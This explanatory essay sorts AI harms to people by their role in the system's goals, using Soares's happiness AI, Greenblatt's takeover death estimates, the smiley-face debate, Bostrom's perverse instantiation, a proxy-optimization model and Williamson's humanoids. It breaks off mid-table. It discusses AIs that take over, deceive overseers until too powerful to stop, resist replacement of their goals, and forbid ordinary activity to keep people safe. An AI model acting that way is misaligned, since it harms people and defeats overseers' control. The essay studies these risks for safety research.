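# AI Goals That Concern People in Distorted Ways, and Whether Harm Typologies Can Classify Them

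## Terminal, instrumental and incidental harm, and the goals that seem not to fit

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often classify the harm a system might do to people by the role that harm plays in the system's goals. Terminal harm is a goal in itself. Instrumental harm is a means to another goal, as when a system removes people who could interfere with it. Incidental harm is a side effect of pursuing a goal and does not help the system. The scheme works well for an AI that is hostile to people or indifferent to them. It works less well for a system that has a goal about people, such as winning their approval, holding their attention, raising their measured happiness or keeping them physically safe, and that harms them by achieving it. Some such systems exist only in thought experiments, but companies have released others to the public.

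In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines two AIs that behave alike in training. Both tell people jokes, buy them flowers and listen when they need company. The first cares about "making people happy". Once it is more capable and operating in the wider world, it forces every human into a separate, heavily defended cell and keeps them full of opiates. The second makes people happy in training but doesn't care about doing so. Its jokes and flowers come from a balance among other goals, such as desires for energy and memory, and greater capability upsets that balance. It eventually spends most of the universe's resources on those other goals, leaving little happiness anywhere.

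The AI that wants happiness needs people, since without them it would have nothing to maximize, and it makes some effort to keep them alive and guarded. The AI that wants energy and memory has no use for people and is indifferent to them. If they die, it is because the AI used something they depended on for another purpose. The happiness AI is neither indifferent nor malicious. "Distorted concern" is a working name for its kind of goal, used here to compare the cases below. An AI with such a goal values some state of people for its own sake, but the goal specifies that state in such a way that reaching it harms them.

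Soares drew the distinction because the remedies differ. With the happiness AI, designers would have to make its concept of happiness match theirs even in extreme situations that only a very powerful system can bring about. With the other AI, they would first have to get it to pursue a single concept, because training had produced a jumble that happened to balance near the target. Soares also expected the objection that a smarter AI would know what people mean by happiness. He agreed that it would, and remarked that GPT-4 could already explain why drugging isolated people does not count as making them happy. But a system can understand happiness accurately and still pursue a different concept of it, and better understanding does not by itself replace the concept it pursues.

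Some commenters on the post did not accept the distinction. One argued that the two AIs differ only in degree, because each acquired a wrong goal and one of those goals is just tidier. Another pointed out that an AI rewarded for making people happy, which then does so with heroin, is still scoring well on its training objective, so the fault lies with whoever specified the objective. These are fair points about how the failures arise, but they matter less for sorting harms, which depends on the goal the system ends up with. A world of drugged and guarded prisoners is plainly a different result from a world that a machine has used up for energy. Soares allowed that both could happen at once, with an AI spending most of its resources on memory and energy and a small fraction on drugged, human-like shells.

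### Final goals, proxies and a test for side effects

A final goal, often called a terminal goal, is something a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means to another goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate the difference with a coffee-fetching robot in *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The robot will keep out of the way of a truck if it recognizes that it can't deliver coffee once wrecked, even if it has no fear of death.

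Designers can rarely write down what they want in a form a machine can optimize, so they use a measurable proxy instead. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a case in which a company instructs an AI agent to reduce churn, the rate at which customers cancel. The agent finds that aggressive, guilt-laden messages reduce cancellations, and it escalates until it is harassing people. Presumably the company wanted customers who were glad to stay, and used the cancellation rate as a proxy for that.

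*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for distinguishing side effects from outcomes an agent intended. Suppose an agent takes action *a* and outcome *o* follows. The agent intended *o* if some other action *a′* would become just as good to the agent if it were also certain to bring about *o*. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he had been certain to get the money anyway, he would have left the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car had been certain to burn anyway, he would still have set the fire, so the loss of the car was a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

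The same test counts every useful step toward a goal as intended. A coffee robot that buys beans, runs the espresso machine and resists being switched off intends all three, because it would skip any step that was sure to happen without its help. The test therefore separates ends and means from side effects, but it doesn't separate terminal from instrumental harm. Harm is terminal if the agent would still want it when nothing useful followed from it, as a sadist would. If a coffee robot injured someone reaching for its off switch, the harm would be instrumental, because the robot would not want the injury for its own sake. Alice's car is an example of incidental harm.

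Saying that a machine "wants" or "intends" something can seem to attribute a mind to software. Ward and colleagues address this concern with a second, purely behavioral version of their definition, which depends on how a system would change its behavior if circumstances changed. Neither version requires the system to have feelings, and the two agree if the system reliably takes the best action for its goal and adapts its behavior only when it benefits from doing so.

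Beliefs do matter, however. In an old philosophical example that the paper borrows, Louis sets out to kill his uncle, but is so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend that death, because he believed the pedestrian was a stranger. An AI whose model of the world contained happy people but no notion of a person harmed by sedation would be in a similar position. On Soares's account, a powerful AI is more likely to resemble Bob. It would understand perfectly well what people would say about the cells, but that knowledge would have no bearing on its choice. Bob, though, could in principle have had his fire with the car parked elsewhere, whereas it is hard to see how anyone could be kept permanently on opiates without being harmed.

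### Where the vocabulary comes from

The three labels have separate histories. The contrast between means and side effects is far older than computing and belongs to the doctrine of double effect, a principle about when a person may cause serious harm to achieve a good end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, Thomas Aquinas defended killing in self-defense on the ground that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. Later philosophers compare two bomber pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve, while the tactical bomber hits a military target and foresees that just as many civilians will die. An older version of the entry uses two of the three labels, contrasting "incidentally" with "instrumentally" causing death.

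Moral philosophers use this distinction to decide what a person may do, while writers on AI mostly use it to predict what a system will do. A system that harms people as a means to its goal has no reason to continue once the harm no longer serves that goal. A system that harms people as a by-product may stop if it has an easy, harmless way to reach its goal. Neither change would stop a system whose goal is the harm itself.

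Authors use these terms differently. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts futures with astronomical amounts of suffering into incidental, agential and natural ones. Agential suffering comes from an agent that actively wants to cause harm, out of sadism, hatred or revenge, or to carry out a threat. Natural suffering can occur without a powerful agent. Incidental suffering arises when an efficient way to achieve some goal involves suffering, including experiments on sentient minds to gain information. This report calls harm that is itself useful in this way instrumental. Holden Karnofsky, in the Cold Takes essay *Why Would AI Aim to Defeat Humanity*, uses "incidental" more narrowly, for the damage done by systems that are not aiming at the wrong states of the world. He considers these systems much less dangerous than ones that are.

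Other typologies leave out the system's motive. *Who Owns This Agent?* classifies the harassing retention agent under unintentional harm because its criterion is whether the human operator intended harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) classifies harm by whether the reason for it lay within the system or its training. It defines misalignment as knowingly causing harm against the developers' intent, where "knowingly" covers any factor the system could in principle have predicted. Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what pleases them even when it is inaccurate or against their interests, counts as misalignment, along with deception and scheming. A joke about death told to a user who, unknown to the system, is at a funeral counts only as a mistake. This is a sensible way to divide engineering work, but it groups flattery with scheming, which a typology based on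 motive should separate.

### Three ways to die in a takeover

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, used all three categories of harm, though not under these names, in the organization's September 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He asked how many people would die if misaligned AIs, acting flatly against their developers' intentions and under no human group's control, seized effectively all power. He called the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. His figures are guesses, and all of them assume that a takeover has happened.

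| Why people die | Kind of harm | Greenblatt's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Killing helps AIs to take power or keep it | Instrumental | About 25% of people in expectation and a 5% chance of extinction, if industrial expansion has not already caused it |
| Industrial expansion makes the planet unlivable | Mostly incidental | About 30% of people in expectation; a 25% chance that a high fraction die, including a 15% chance of extinction |
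| An AI wants to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing | Terminal harm or distorted concern | An 8% chance of many deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction |

Greenblatt's overall estimate was about a 25% chance of extinction. He expected around 35% of people to die in the other 75% of cases, which adds roughly 25 percentage points and brings the expected death toll to about 50% of people. One commenter said they had no idea how seriously to take such percentages. Greenblatt did not think the exact figures matter much, since on typical worldviews an expected toll of 25% would justify much the same action today as one of 90%.

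Expedient killing is clearly instrumental. Greenblatt expected more of it from weaker AIs, which would find it harder to secure their position with people still around. Expansion would kill people because the AIs, or their successors, would boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy and material. Most of those deaths would be a by-product, although he also had in mind people who die because they are mildly in the way, and it is less clear whether their deaths are a side effect or a means. His guess at the chance that expansion would kill people is well below certainty because sparing them would take very few resources, and he thought it more likely than not that the AIs would have some slight motive to do so.

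The last row of the table concerns distorted goals. Greenblatt suggested that an AI could form preferences about people, or about some proxy that involves them, because people are prominent in its training. He considered this unlikely to matter much, since an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people now alive. His estimate also includes AIs that hurt people to carry out a threat, which is instrumental harm. The 8% and the 4% therefore cover a mixture of motives, and neither is an estimate of the probability of distorted concern alone.

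In a footnote, Greenblatt also counts a person as dead if an AI modifies them without their informed consent in a way they would consider as bad as death, or in a way that turns them into an extremely different person. He gives the example, which he calls unlikely, of an AI that rewires everyone's brain to make them highly approving of it. Copying people into computers against their will also counts as death, unless they would be fine with it on reflection. He uses "extinction" to mean that every human is dead in this broader sense within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. Humanity would therefore count as extinct if an AI rewired everyone in this way, even if they were all still biologically alive.

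Defining death this widely makes sense because nobody deciding how much to fear a takeover would feel reassured to learn that the bodies survive. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only events that kill all or almost all humans, and on a literal reading Soares's world of opiate cells would not qualify. But if forced approval counts as death, an AI that wanted people to approve of it falls into the same category as an AI that wanted them dead, and readers can no longer tell from the category which of the two to guard against. The wide definition also misses some harms. Prisoners whose minds the AI left alone would not obviously count as dead, and Greenblatt noted separately that people who are still alive could suffer outcomes as bad as death or worse.

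### Three questions for each case

The questions that follow are a device for comparing the cases in later sections, with no standing as an established test.

1. Is the goal about people, so that it would be meaningless without them?
2. Would the AI be content if it got what it wants with nobody harmed?
3. Is the harm the aim, a step toward it, a by-product, or part of the very state aimed at?

Asking whether the goal is about people identifies indifference. An AI whose goal is to acquire energy can still pursue it after the last human dies. The happiness AI can't, and neither can a sadist, so a "yes" doesn't distinguish concern from cruelty. The answer can also be unclear. Soares's drugged, human-like shells suggest a goal that was originally about people but came to be satisfied by a substitute. The retention agent's goal is also about people, but only in the sense that there is no churn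 to reduce without customers.

The sadist is the only one of these AIs whose goal can't be met without harm. The energy-seeking AI could meet its goal harmlessly, and so, in principle, could the happiness AI: if jokes and flowers raised its measure of happiness as much as opiates do, it would have no reason to prefer opiates. But an AI whose goal doesn't require harm can still cause it. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender system whose only goal is that the user watches. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and will watch either a show that fits this taste or an addictive one. If the recommender can infer the user's taste, both options always succeed, and it has no preference between them. If it can't, guessing the user's taste succeeds only half the time, while addictive content still always succeeds. The recommender then harms the user by choosing addictive content,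 even though its goal hasn't changed.

Whether a harm is terminal, instrumental or incidental is the hardest thing to settle, and intuition is a poor guide. Joshua Knobe's experiments, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, showed that people are more willing to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. The counterfactual test does better on some parts of Soares's example. The heavily defended cells are a means to the AI's goal, since it would not bother with them if its prisoners were certain to stay safe and sedated anyway. The prisoners also lose their work, their friends and the use of their minds. Guaranteeing that loss some other way would not give the AI what it is after, so the test, taken literally, classes the loss as a side effect. That seems wrong, or at least incomplete, because the loss is hardly separate from the drugged condition the AI is trying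 to produce.

Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of closeness: some harms are so close to what an agent intends that calling them merely foreseen seems like a trick of wording. According to the encyclopedia, no clear resolution has emerged. Warren Quinn proposed avoiding the problem by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something in order to further its purpose through their involvement. The harm itself need not be useful. The happiness AI's victims fit this description closely, unlike people who die when an AI boils the oceans. But the terror bomber's victims fit it too, so Quinn's test does not distinguish distorted concern from ordinary harm as a means. This is why "part of the very state aimed at" is a separate possible answer.

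How to classify the harm done by Greenblatt's brain-rewiring AI can depend heavily on facts that an observer would not see. If the AI values approval for its own sake, the altered minds are part of the state it aims at. If it wants approval so that nobody will try to switch it off, the altered minds are a means to that end, and it would have no reason to rewire anyone if it had a more reliable form of protection. It might also have both motives, with neither strong enough alone. Ward and colleagues give a similar example of a donor who gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, but who would keep the money if only one of these reasons applied. If the AI's motives combine in this way, Ward and colleagues' refined definition counts both the approval and the protection as intended.

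## Maximizing measured happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Bill Hibbard (2001), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, proposed building machines that love people. He rejected Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because he thought laws are always ambiguous, and he worried about a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. He wanted machines to have emotions instead. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines learned into more intelligent machines as the values that reinforce their behavior, so that human happiness would reward the machine and unhappiness would punish it. The machine could also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and treat those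 predictions as values too.

Hibbard saw some of the dangers. If a machine maximized average happiness, the deaths of unhappy people might raise its score, so he modeled it on a mother who values each of her children and gives the most attention to those who need it most. He also thought it risky to make machines want human company, since some people prefer to be alone. He suggested instead rewarding a machine when people want to be with it, so that it would try to attract them without forcing itself on them.

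### Tiny smiling faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the idea on a mailing list in May 2003. He wrote that a machine with these values could satisfy them with a drug he called "euphoride", or with quintillions of tiny mannequins that made the right faces and sounds. It would seem to work until it was able to replace people and calculated that it could win the fight. Hibbard answered that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world, which would connect happiness with family life, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was a simple value that moved him, but it never made him think of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. Presumably, though, Hibbard cared about his wife as well as the sound, and the dispute was over whether a machine that began by valuing only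 the sound would come to care about the person too.

Three years later, in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky used the proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether an AI built this way would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this scenario contradictory because it assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

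Yudkowsky replied by email that an AI is its code, rather than something that reviews its code and rejects it if it does the wrong thing. Early in its development, the AI would be unable to make molecular smileys, so its makers would have no occasion to teach it that such smileys don't count. By the time it could make them, its makers' frowns would matter very little to it compared with a vast number of tiny smiles.

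Yudkowsky developed the point in the essay *Magical Categories*, which separates discriminating from classifying. A computer can easily discriminate between a smiley and a human face because the two images contain different pixels, but the images don't determine whether to classify both as smiles or only one. If the training examples are smiles labeled positive and frowns, cats, boats and cars labeled negative, a rule that includes molecular smileys fits them as well as a rule that excludes them. He illustrated this with a story, which he admitted might not be true, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. All their photographs of tanks came from cloudy days and all their photographs of empty forest from sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

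In his last reply of June 2006, Hibbard pointed out that people agree on most classifications, and agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley is not a human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if agreement with people reinforced its learning. He also withdrew the hard-wired part of his proposal, saying the machine should instead keep relearning from people what happiness looks like, a change he had already made in a 2004 paper. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would recur, because the machine could then mass-produce things it would count as programmers saying yes.

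A machine could also recognize people correctly and alter them, a simpler failure that neither man's position on classification addresses. *Magical Categories* points out near the end that even with a flawless concept of a human smile, a superintelligence could wire real faces into permanent smiles and start copying them. Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, had suggested that the machine could leave everyone's pleasure centers switched on. Hibbard responded that hardly anyone would recognize such people as having long-term life satisfaction, which involves being active, loving others and doing meaningful work, and that the machine wouldn't either. Powell objected that he cared about what people say they want, while Hibbard's machine would consider only what makes them happy.

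In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (September 2012), Hibbard conceded something close to Powell's objection. A machine rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would maximize its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He still considered the smiley argument wrong, and now also moot. The error he admitted matters more here because a machine that makes people easier to satisfy has a goal about them and harms them by achieving it, whereas one that makes tiny faces can reach its goal without people. Replacing smiles with a richer measure of a good life doesn't remove that danger, since the machine can still change the people whose satisfaction it measures.

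### Perverse instantiation

The best-known versions of these examples are in *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where an AI satisfies a stated goal in a way that defeats its programmers' intention. The academic John Danaher discussed the examples for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). In one, programmers tell an AI to make people smile, expecting it to tell jokes, but it paralyzes everyone's facial muscles into permanent smiles because that takes less effort. If the programmers forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it implants electrodes in the pleasure centers of their brains and keeps them in permanent bliss. Each amendment blocks one method, and the programmers can only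 block methods they have thought of.

Perverse instantiation is one of three "malignant failure modes" in the book. In the second, infrastructure profusion, an AI turns most of the available resources into infrastructure for some innocent-looking goal. An AI asked to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, might convert the solar system into a computer. In the third, mind crime, the AI mistreats minds inside its computations, for example by simulating people to learn about human psychology and then deleting them. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, a malignant failure involves human extinction and allows no second try. It also requires a good deal of success, since only a very capable AI can fail so badly. Keeping people on electrodes fits the guide's definition poorly, because they would still be alive.

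Perverse instantiation is also a wider category than distorted concern. An AI told to maximize its own reward signal might seize the signal and hold it at full strength. The guide treats this as perverse instantiation, while Danaher discusses it under infrastructure profusion, because the AI might then take control of everything else to keep receiving its reward. Under either classification, the goal has nothing to do with people, and an AI that took people apart to protect its reward signal would be as indifferent to them as one that did so for energy.

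### Whether a clever machine would know better

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that the whole class of scenarios is incoherent. One example he criticized, by Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a superintelligence that is told to maximize happiness and finds it easier to rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build them a utopia. Loosemore wrote that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, so it is odd to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent.

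Loosemore argued that a superintelligent AI would know that its own reasoning is fallible. Its abstract concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors, its knowledge goes out of date, and it has to cut searches short when resources run out. If its programmers told it that the dopamine plan violently conflicted with what they intended and must come from a design error, disaster would follow only if the AI replied that it didn't care. Loosemore thought this reply required a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which the AI can't consider that its reasoning has led to an absurd conclusion. He argued that no coherent intelligence could hold this doctrine while knowing it was fallible, and he expected such a system to notice the flaw and modify itself to become safe.

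Loosemore blamed the mistake on a design with explicit goal statements and a single number to maximize. He preferred systems that satisfy many weak constraints at once, so that context affects every conclusion. He noted that nobody had built a general intelligence of the first kind, while the world's roughly seven billion people were examples of the second.

Bostrom's answer, which Danaher quotes, is that the AI may well understand that the electrodes are not what its programmers meant, but its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. It could still use this knowledge to pretend to share their intentions until it was too powerful for them to stop.

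What the AI could be wrong about depends on its goal. If the goal is to do what its programmers want, then "they want electrodes" is a belief, and all of Loosemore's reasons for self-doubt apply to it. But if the goal is a high reading on some measure of pleasure, the programmers' protest doesn't show that the AI made a mistake, because electrodes do produce a high reading. The AI can accept that its reasoning is fallible and still refuse to change course. Loosemore's argument therefore supports building AIs with the first kind of goal, but doesn't show that an AI with the second kind would switch to the first.

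A similar confusion affects their argument about safety checks. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore proposed a component that compares the AI's plans with its programmers' stated intentions, and asked why an AI that had to consult its programmers before acting would rewire them first. Both were right, but about different designs. A goal of maximizing satisfaction rewards the AI for tampering with its programmers' answer, while a rule that it must ask before acting does not.

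Language models have settled part of the dispute by showing that Hibbard was right to expect that a capable machine could distinguish a smiley from a person roughly as people do. They learn human concepts from enormous amounts of text before receiving much training to pursue goals. Designers can now refer to their intentions in ordinary words and expect a system to understand them, whereas the old examples assumed that designers would have to fix the goal while the machine understood very little.

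Yudkowsky does not accept that this counts against him. In a 2024 note added to his older essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he said he had never argued that a superintelligence would find human values hard to understand or predict. His claim was about how complex those values are, and therefore how much designers must get into an AI for it to want the right things. That is consistent with his 2006 remark that the AI is the code. The tank story supports his case less than it used to, since a language model could now supply the classifier that judges what counts as happiness, though a system can still satisfy a good classifier by unwelcome means.

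A more recent essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts that strange or slightly flawed motives would be a problem in an AI that optimizes the world according to its own values. It recommends aiming instead for an AI that follows instructions in safe ways. What matters most then is that the AI's motives lead it to reject rogue options, which the essay argues leaves much more room for error. An AI asked to cheer people up would not need a perfect theory of happiness, provided it reliably refused to put electrodes in their heads. If that is right, the dispute is now mainly about whether the AI would still refuse when complying would raise its score, rather than whether a machine can grasp what people mean by happiness.

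### How leaving freedom out of the goal can destroy it

The examples so far are stories, and their writers may have picked the worst endings. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows mathematically when such endings follow. In its model, the state of the world consists of several attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. A constraint limits which states are possible, and increasing any attribute uses up some of what the constraint allows. Once the limit is reached, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

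The person can't describe everything they care about, so they give a robot a proxy that rises with some of those attributes and leaves out the rest. The robot changes the world in small steps to increase the proxy, and eventually gets as close as it can to the highest possible score. If the process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum, even though the robot isn't trying to reduce any of them. Suppose one were still above its minimum. The robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

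Suppose a person has two attributes, pleasure and freedom. The person's utility is the sum of the two, but the proxy counts only pleasure. Neither attribute can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. This form of constraint comes from an example by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, but the numbers here are invented to show the mechanism. When the robot begins, the person has little pleasure and a lot of freedom.

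| Pleasure (counted) | Freedom (left out) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

At first the robot does what its designers hoped. The person gains more pleasure than they lose in freedom and is better off. Utility peaks when the two are equal, but the robot continues because the proxy keeps rising. The last step in the table adds 0.4 units of pleasure and removes 2.8 units of freedom. Someone who checked only the pleasure column would see improvement at every step.

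Reaching the minimum can still leave the person better off, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out. If a law the robot couldn't break kept freedom from falling below 6, the robot would stop with pleasure at 8 and utility at 14, which is higher than at the start. Their second theorem covers cases where the outcome is certain to be bad. It requires that pushing any attribute far enough, up or down, leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at or above that level is compact.) This is true, for example, if each further unit of an attribute adds less utility relative to the resources it takes, and two technical conditions also hold. When the requirement is met, utility will end up below any given level if the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough.

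These results depend on the robot having exhausted every way to increase pleasure without reducing anything else, which is rare in ordinary life. Freedom often helps people enjoy themselves, and a weak system with plenty of slack could increase both pleasure and freedom. Conflict becomes unavoidable only when the slack is gone, which may be why so many of the thought experiments involve a machine that behaves well until it is powerful. The results also assume that pleasure and freedom compete for the same resources. Electrodes make this assumption plausible, because a brain held in constant bliss has little capacity left for making choices.

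Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyzed two remedies. One is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain for the person. In the example, this would leave pleasure at 2.8, because the starting state already uses everything the constraint allows. It would also be hard to apply, since the robot would have to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. The other remedy is for people to replace the proxy at regular intervals as conditions change. This can work in theory, but it depends on the robot accepting the new proxy, and the AI in Bostrom's reply to the skeptics would have a motive to prevent the replacement.

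A proxy that leaves nothing out can still fail if it rewards a means as though it were an end. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy matches the true reward everywhere except at an intermediate goal, where it gives a twentieth of the reward for the final goal. An agent that goes on to the final goal receives the large reward but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. An agent that stays at the intermediate goal keeps receiving the small reward and has a higher average, so staying there is the best policy under the proxy. The example is artificial, but a smile or a moment of pleasure could easily play the same role if a machine learns to produce these signs that things are going well instead of making things go well.

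### Whether permanent pleasure would be a harm

A hedonist, who holds that pleasure is the only thing good in itself for a person, can question whether the electrodes harm anyone. If they are right, a world of people in constant bliss is a success, however strange it looks from outside, and the zero in the freedom column harms nobody. But a hedonist has as much reason as anyone else to object to the paralyzed faces and the molecular smileys, because a paralyzed face can smile without the person feeling any pleasure, and a molecular smiley isn't part of a person at all.

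The usual argument against hedonism is the experience machine, a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and asked whether they would plug in. Muehlhauser's *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* describes a harsher version, in which scientists offer to connect you to a machine that gives you the greatest possible pleasure for an abnormally long life, and then to launch you into deep space where nobody can ever interfere. He reports that most people refuse because they also want to travel and to help the people they love.

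Muehlhauser supported this intuition with evidence from neuroscience that wanting something and liking it depend on separate though overlapping pathways in the brain. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, still enjoy chocolate milk as much as other people do. Mice with raised dopamine levels work harder for sweet food but show no more enjoyment of it. He concluded that people want more than pleasure, and that programming an AI to maximize pleasure would therefore not make it safe.

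Commenters found several gaps in this argument. One said he would accept the machine if it provided a convincing world instead of a crude drip. Another doubted that people's answers predict what they would do, since some find it hard to stop playing *World of Warcraft*, and suspected that the streets would be empty if such machines were cheap. A third observed that if wanting and liking are separate, a better machine would stimulate both. This last objection exposes the main weakness of the neuroscience, which is that a hedonist can accept its finding that people want things other than pleasure and still say they would be better off without those wants.

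The experience machine therefore falls short of refuting hedonism, but it does show that many people would refuse to plug in if asked in advance. Nobody asks the people in Bostrom's example. Forcing the electrodes on them would wrong them on any view that gives weight to consent or to what people want for their own lives. Only someone confident that pleasure is all that matters, and that the machine has measured it correctly, could call the result harmless. Hibbard did not hold that position. He wanted his machine to value long-term life satisfaction instead of immediate pleasure, and in 2012 he admitted that even this would give it a reason to alter people.

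### The three questions

Whether the goal is about people depends on what counts toward the measure. If tiny faces or mannequins count, the machine can keep pursuing its goal after the last human has died, and it has no reason to involve people once it finds something easier to make. If only living humans count, the machine needs them to pursue its goal.

A machine with a fixed target could stop at a state in which nobody is harmed, such as the one in the second row of the table. A maximizer would abandon that state as soon as it found that less freedom allowed more pleasure. Bostrom doubted that fixed targets would help much. An AI told to make at least a million paperclips could never be quite certain that it had made them, so it would keep making more. A machine with a happiness quota might keep strengthening the electrodes for the same reason. The machine would not value the harm itself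 in either case.

The kind of harm varies from one version to the next. The harm is incidental if people die because a machine has used their surroundings to make smiling faces, and instrumental if the machine kills them because they might stop it. The robot in the model also does instrumental harm when it cuts freedom to release resources for pleasure, since it would leave freedom alone if the resources came from somewhere else. The electrodes, like the opiates in Soares's example, are harder to classify because, for anyone who rejects hedonism, the harm is part of the bliss the machine aims for.

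## Keeping people safe by confining them

An AI might aim to protect people instead of pleasing them. Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", published in Astounding Science Fiction (1947), imagines where that could lead. Small black robots called humanoids, all controlled by one brain on a distant planet, arrive in a small town. Their Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." They offer every home a free trial, then ask people to sign over their property in exchange for service. Within a day or two they are working in the drugstore and helping the police. Eventually they supervise everything people do, and they operate on the brains of people who resist, to make them happy.

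The magazine's readers already knew Isaac Asimov's benevolent robots. William H. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”*, notes that Williamson looked at Asimov's kind of robot from a different angle rather than returning to the older theme of hostile machines. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The inaction clause means that a robot must attend to every risk people run, whereas one that only had to avoid injuring them could stand still.

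### From the directive to the restrictions

The directive requires the humanoids to obey people and to guard them, but doesn't rank these duties. In practice, the humanoids put guarding first and obey an order only if carrying it out puts nobody at risk. When Underhill says he would rather run his own business, support his family and take care of himself, a humanoid replies that the Prime Directive makes this impossible. It explains that people no longer need to look after themselves, because the humanoids exist to ensure their safety and happiness.

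Most of the restrictions follow from that ranking. When Underhill drives through a stop light, a humanoid pulls him over and tells him driving is much too dangerous for human beings. Humanoids have sharper senses, so they will drive every car. They prohibit suicide because it is a death. Paid work exposes people to some risk, and a humanoid can do it better. Underhill enjoys repairing things around the house, and by the same reasoning he would lose his hammer. Kirkus Reviews describes a world in which anything dangerous, exciting or new is forbidden. New things are presumably forbidden because nobody yet knows how dangerous they are.

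Justifying the surgery requires one more premise, that misery is a kind of harm. Confinement makes people miserable. Restoring their freedom would relieve the misery but bring back the risk. An operation relieves the misery without lifting the restrictions. Underhill's lodger Sledge, who turns out to have invented the humanoids, tries to destroy their central brain. The humanoids operate on him, and he returns with no memory of his earlier life, saying that he is happy.

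A humanoid has already assured Underhill that humanoids can't injure anyone except to prevent a greater injury to someone else. Sledge's operation could fit that exception, since he attacked the machine that protects everybody. But in the closing scene, quoted in Galaxy Press' *The Story Behind Jack Williamson’s With Folded Hands*, a terrified Underhill insists that he is perfectly happy and that the robot won't have to operate on him. He is no threat to anyone by then, so if his fear is justified, the humanoids regard the operation as a treatment rather than an injury.

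Much of this is hard to object to early in the story. Stopping a driver who has run a light is ordinary policing, and a robot chauffeur is a convenience if the passenger can send it away. One of Underhill's salesmen cheerfully quits because his new humanoid says he needn't work any more. Protection becomes captivity when refusing it no longer has any effect, and for Underhill this happens without physical force. A humanoid leaves him a contract and asks him to say when he wishes to sign. By the end of the day his customers have left and his bank has refused him further credit.

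### Why every ban raises the score

A competent AI with no malice could behave like this. Suppose its only goal is to minimize injuries and deaths. If activity *i* causes *r<sub>i</sub>* injuries a year, and *b* injuries would happen whatever people did, the expected total is *b* plus the sum of all the *r<sub>i</sub>*. Banning activity *i* lowers the total by *r<sub>i</sub>*. Since every activity carries some risk, the total is lowest when every activity is banned.

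In this invented example, 1,000 people suffer 10 injuries a year from driving, 5 from woodwork, 4 from swimming, 1 from visiting friends, and 2 that would happen even if they stayed in bed. They would accept 6 injuries a year to drive themselves rather than have a robot drive them, 12 to do woodwork, 15 to swim and 300 to see their friends. The last column of the table is the total number of injuries people would accept for the activities they still have, minus the number they still suffer.

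| What the AI has banned | Injuries a year | Score if only injuries count | Score if the activities count too |
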